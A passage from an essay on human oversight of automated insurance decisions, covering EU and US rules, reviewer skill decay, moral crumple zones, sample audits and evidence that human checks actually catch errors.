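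EIOPA's *Opinion on Artificial Intelligence governance and risk management* (2025) fills part of the gap for fraud models and claims software. It explains to national supervisors how existing insurance law applies to AI systems that the AI Act does not treat as high-risk. EIOPA expects insurers to assign responsibility for human oversight and to train staff for their roles, with stricter measures where a system could do more harm. An opinion has less legal force than a statute, and training staff does not necessarily give them practice at deciding files without the software.

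### What American rules require

States regulate most insurance in the United States, so the rules vary. In December 2023 the National Association of Insurance Commissioners adopted a model bulletin on AI, which about half the states have issued to the insurers they supervise. The bulletin says that existing law applies to decisions made with AI and that each insurer should have a written programme for governing its use of AI. The programme should include continuing training and supervision of staff, but the bulletin does not require anyone to practise making decisions without AI.

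It also lets insurers adjust their controls to the risk, based partly on how involved people are in the final decision. This makes sense if those people catch errors, but if they don't, an insurer could rely on their involvement to justify lighter controls on a system that nobody is effectively checking.

In 2026 twelve states were trying out the NAIC's evaluation tool, a set of questions examiners can use to find out where an insurer uses AI and how it manages the risks. Regulators should learn more from the answers about how often people take part in decisions, but they would also need test results to learn whether those people could spot a mistake.

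Some states have made stricter rules about denials in health insurance, and some regulate the staff of special investigation units (SIUs).

| Rule | Who has to do the work | What it requires about skill |
|---|---|---|
| California, medical denials (from 2025) | A licensed professional who considers the patient's history and circumstances | Competence in the clinical issue |
| Arizona, medical denials (from July 2026) | A medical director who reviews each denial individually | Independent medical judgement |
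| Texas, medical denials (from 2025) | A person, since an automated system may not make the decision even in part | Nothing beyond the existing rules for reviewers |
| California, SIUs | Investigators who know claims practice, fraud patterns and red flags | Knowledge on appointment and regular training |
| New York, SIUs | Investigators with specified education or experience | Qualifications on appointment and in-service training |

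Arizona's law bars a medical director from relying solely on recommendations from any other source, which rules out adopting the software's answer without further thought. Signing denials 50 at a time would be hard to reconcile with that rule. But a doctor can spend ten minutes on a file and still defer to the software, and an examiner who reads the file afterwards will struggle to tell whether the doctor deferred or made an independent judgment.

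The SIU rules come closest to protecting the skills of fraud investigators, but they date from a time when adjusters chose most of the cases. An investigator could have the right degree, attend every course on new kinds of fraud and still see only claims that a model has flagged. New York also expects an insurer to justify its staffing with figures such as the number of claims it receives and the amount of suspected fraud it detects. If the insurer's model misses a type of fraud, the amount detected will be too low, and the unit may look larger than it needs to be.

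Aviation regulators limit how long a pilot can go without flying, but none of these rules sets a similar limit for reviewers. The American rules on denials mostly protect the customer's right to a decision by a qualified person. Legislators may have assumed that anyone with the right licence or job title has the skill to make that decision, which was reasonable when reviewers spent their days reviewing files.

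### From responsibility to practice

There is an argument that insurers should go further than these rules and keep their staff in practice. It has three premises:

1. People can be responsible for a decision only if they can detect when it is wrong.
2. They keep that ability only by practising such decisions.
3. Automation takes the practice away.

If all three are true, an insurer that automates its decisions and holds its employees responsible for them gradually makes that responsibility impossible to fulfil.

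The first premise is convincing if "responsible" means deserving blame. Suppose an underwriter approves a life insurance policy at too low a premium because the software misread a liver test. If she has never learned to interpret liver tests, it seems unfair to blame her for missing the error. Blaming her would be fairer if she had ignored training her employer offered, as one of the accountants at AccComp often did, since people can be to blame for their own ignorance. But the premise fails if "responsible" means having to pay compensation, because the law often makes companies pay for harm that nobody there could have detected.

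The duty to explain a decision lies between the two. A customer who is refused can reasonably expect someone to tell her why, consider her reply and change the decision if she is right. That person needs to understand the case to some extent, but does not need to outperform the software. Bainbridge thought it an "impossible task" for an operator to check a computer that makes better decisions than the operator does. Explaining a refusal is easier, and the customer often supplies a fact that was missing from the case.

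The ability to detect errors is also not enough. Cigna's doctors presumably had the medical knowledge to question some of the denials they signed, but they could not have used it in 1.2 seconds. The MiDAS examiners could look at a file but had to apply the same rules as the software. People who are responsible for a decision need time, information and permission to disagree, as well as skill, so refresher courses are wasted if the insurer then expects 500 approvals a day.

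The second premise is only roughly true. Skills fade without use, but nobody has measured how fast this happens to underwriters or adjusters. Some errors, such as a missing page or a date of birth in the wrong century, also take little expertise to notice. And staff could practice on old files, which may work as well as live cases.

The third premise depends on the insurer's choices, because automation removes practice only if the insurer lets it. An insurer can set aside ordinary files for its staff or have them decide before they see the software's answer. The argument therefore supports a narrow conclusion. If an insurer wants to blame or rely on an employee for a decision, it has to give her the practice she needs to judge it, or else stop presenting her as the person who decided. The argument does not show that insurers should stop automating.

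### If the company is liable

Legal liability falls largely on the company rather than the employee, so an insurer might reply that none of this matters. The patients sued Cigna, not the doctors who signed the letters. Article 26 of the AI Act puts its duties on the company that uses the system, and the NAIC's bulletin addresses insurers. A company can pay compensation, and it can change the software, which an adjuster usually can't.

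Liability gives an insurer a reason to find its errors only if those errors cost it money. Suppose a health insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 bills of $350 each. If 5% of the patients appeal and all win, it pays $17,500 of the $350,000 it owes, so it would save money by leaving the faulty rule in place. A class action can change this by combining many small losses, which is why the request to represent 3 million people in the Cigna case is important. But that request came more than three years after the patients sued.

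People can still blame the employee when the company is liable. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares such employees to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the nearest person, who may have had little control, protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

One of Elish's examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but the operators believed it had closed because of a control room light that showed only that the valve had received the command to close. Investigators criticised the operators for misunderstanding the situation, although the control room display was misleading. Elish also discusses Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after the autopilot disconnected and the pilots failed to control the aircraft. Many accounts focused more on the pilots'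 mistakes than on the automation that had left them with so little practice.

Elish's idea fits the Cigna case only in part. ProPublica named several medical directors and published the number of claims each had denied, so they took some of the criticism, but the lawsuit is against the company. The doctors' signatures helped Cigna argue in court that medical directors had made the decisions. The judge was unconvinced, at least on the facts the patients alleged. If other courts agree, insurers will find it harder to use a signature as protection when the signer had no real opportunity to disagree.

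An adjuster at a car insurer could easily become a moral crumple zone. Her manager tells her that the fraud score is only advice, but she has 90 files to close by Friday, and overruling the score means writing a paragraph, while agreeing takes one click. If she pays a claim that later turns out to be false, the file will record that she approved it, but not her workload that week or that she last investigated a claim from start to finish four years ago.

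### If auditors check a sample

A different reply is that nobody needs to be able to check individual decisions if the insurer audits enough of them. Suppose a health insurer wants to know how many of its 300,000 automated denials are wrong. If a doctor needs ten minutes to review each one, reviewing them all would take 50,000 hours, but reviewing a random sample of 1,000 would take about 167. If 80 of those are wrong, the insurer can estimate that it has wrongly refused about 24,000 claims, and the true figure is probably between 19,000 and 29,000.

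The insurer learns far more from this than from 300,000 signatures, and may also find out what to fix. If 50 of the 80 errors involve the same blood test, the insurer can correct the rule for that test and rerun all the affected claims. For finding consistent errors across many similar decisions, an audit is clearly better than asking somebody to glance at every file.

But, as with life insurers' hold-out samples, the audit works only if the auditors can recognise a wrong decision. The insurer therefore still needs skilled people, though far fewer than general checking would require, and they can practise their skills by doing the audit. The work would take 167 hours every two months, or about half of one doctor's time.

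Auditing also does nothing for a patient whose denial was wrong for an unusual reason. The insurer knows that thousands of people have a valid complaint, but not who they are. When one of them appeals, somebody has to understand her case. Under the GDPR, a customer who contests an automated decision can ask for a person to intervene, and citing an average error rate would not resolve her complaint. An insurer that relies on audits therefore still needs skilled staff for appeals, and because so few customers appeal, those staff will see a small and unrepresentative selection of its decisions.

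Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, makes a broader case for moving away from individual checkers. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require or recommend human oversight. Some restrict decisions that software makes alone, some require that officials keep the discretion to overrule it, and others ask for human involvement to be meaningful. Drawing on earlier research, he argues that people mostly cannot do what these policies expect. They follow bad advice, overrule good advice and do not reliably correct an algorithm's mistakes.

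Green thinks such policies can do harm as well as fail. They give the public a false sense of security, so an agency can introduce a flawed system by promising that an official will have the final say, then blame the official if something goes wrong. He proposes that agencies first justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that people can oversee it in the way proposed. The plans should go through public review before the agency proceeds.

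Private insurers do not answer to voters, so an insurance regulator would have to do that review. Green's evidence also comes largely from experiments and from public services such as courts, where the decisions differ from those in insurance. Some human discretion does help, as it did in the trade-credit experiment. Green's demand for evidence is still reasonable to apply to insurers, because it does not assume that oversight always fails.

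An insurer could produce such evidence fairly cheaply by mixing 100 denials that it knows to be wrong into a doctor's usual batches and counting how many she stops before the letters go out. If she stops 80, her signature is a real safeguard, but if she stops three, the insurer could repeat the test with more time per file. A much better result would mean that she had been rushed, while another poor one would point to missing information, inattention or a lack of skill. Article 26 does not prevent a European supervisor from asking a life insurer for similar results about its underwriters, as proof of competence, once the duty takes effect in December 2027.
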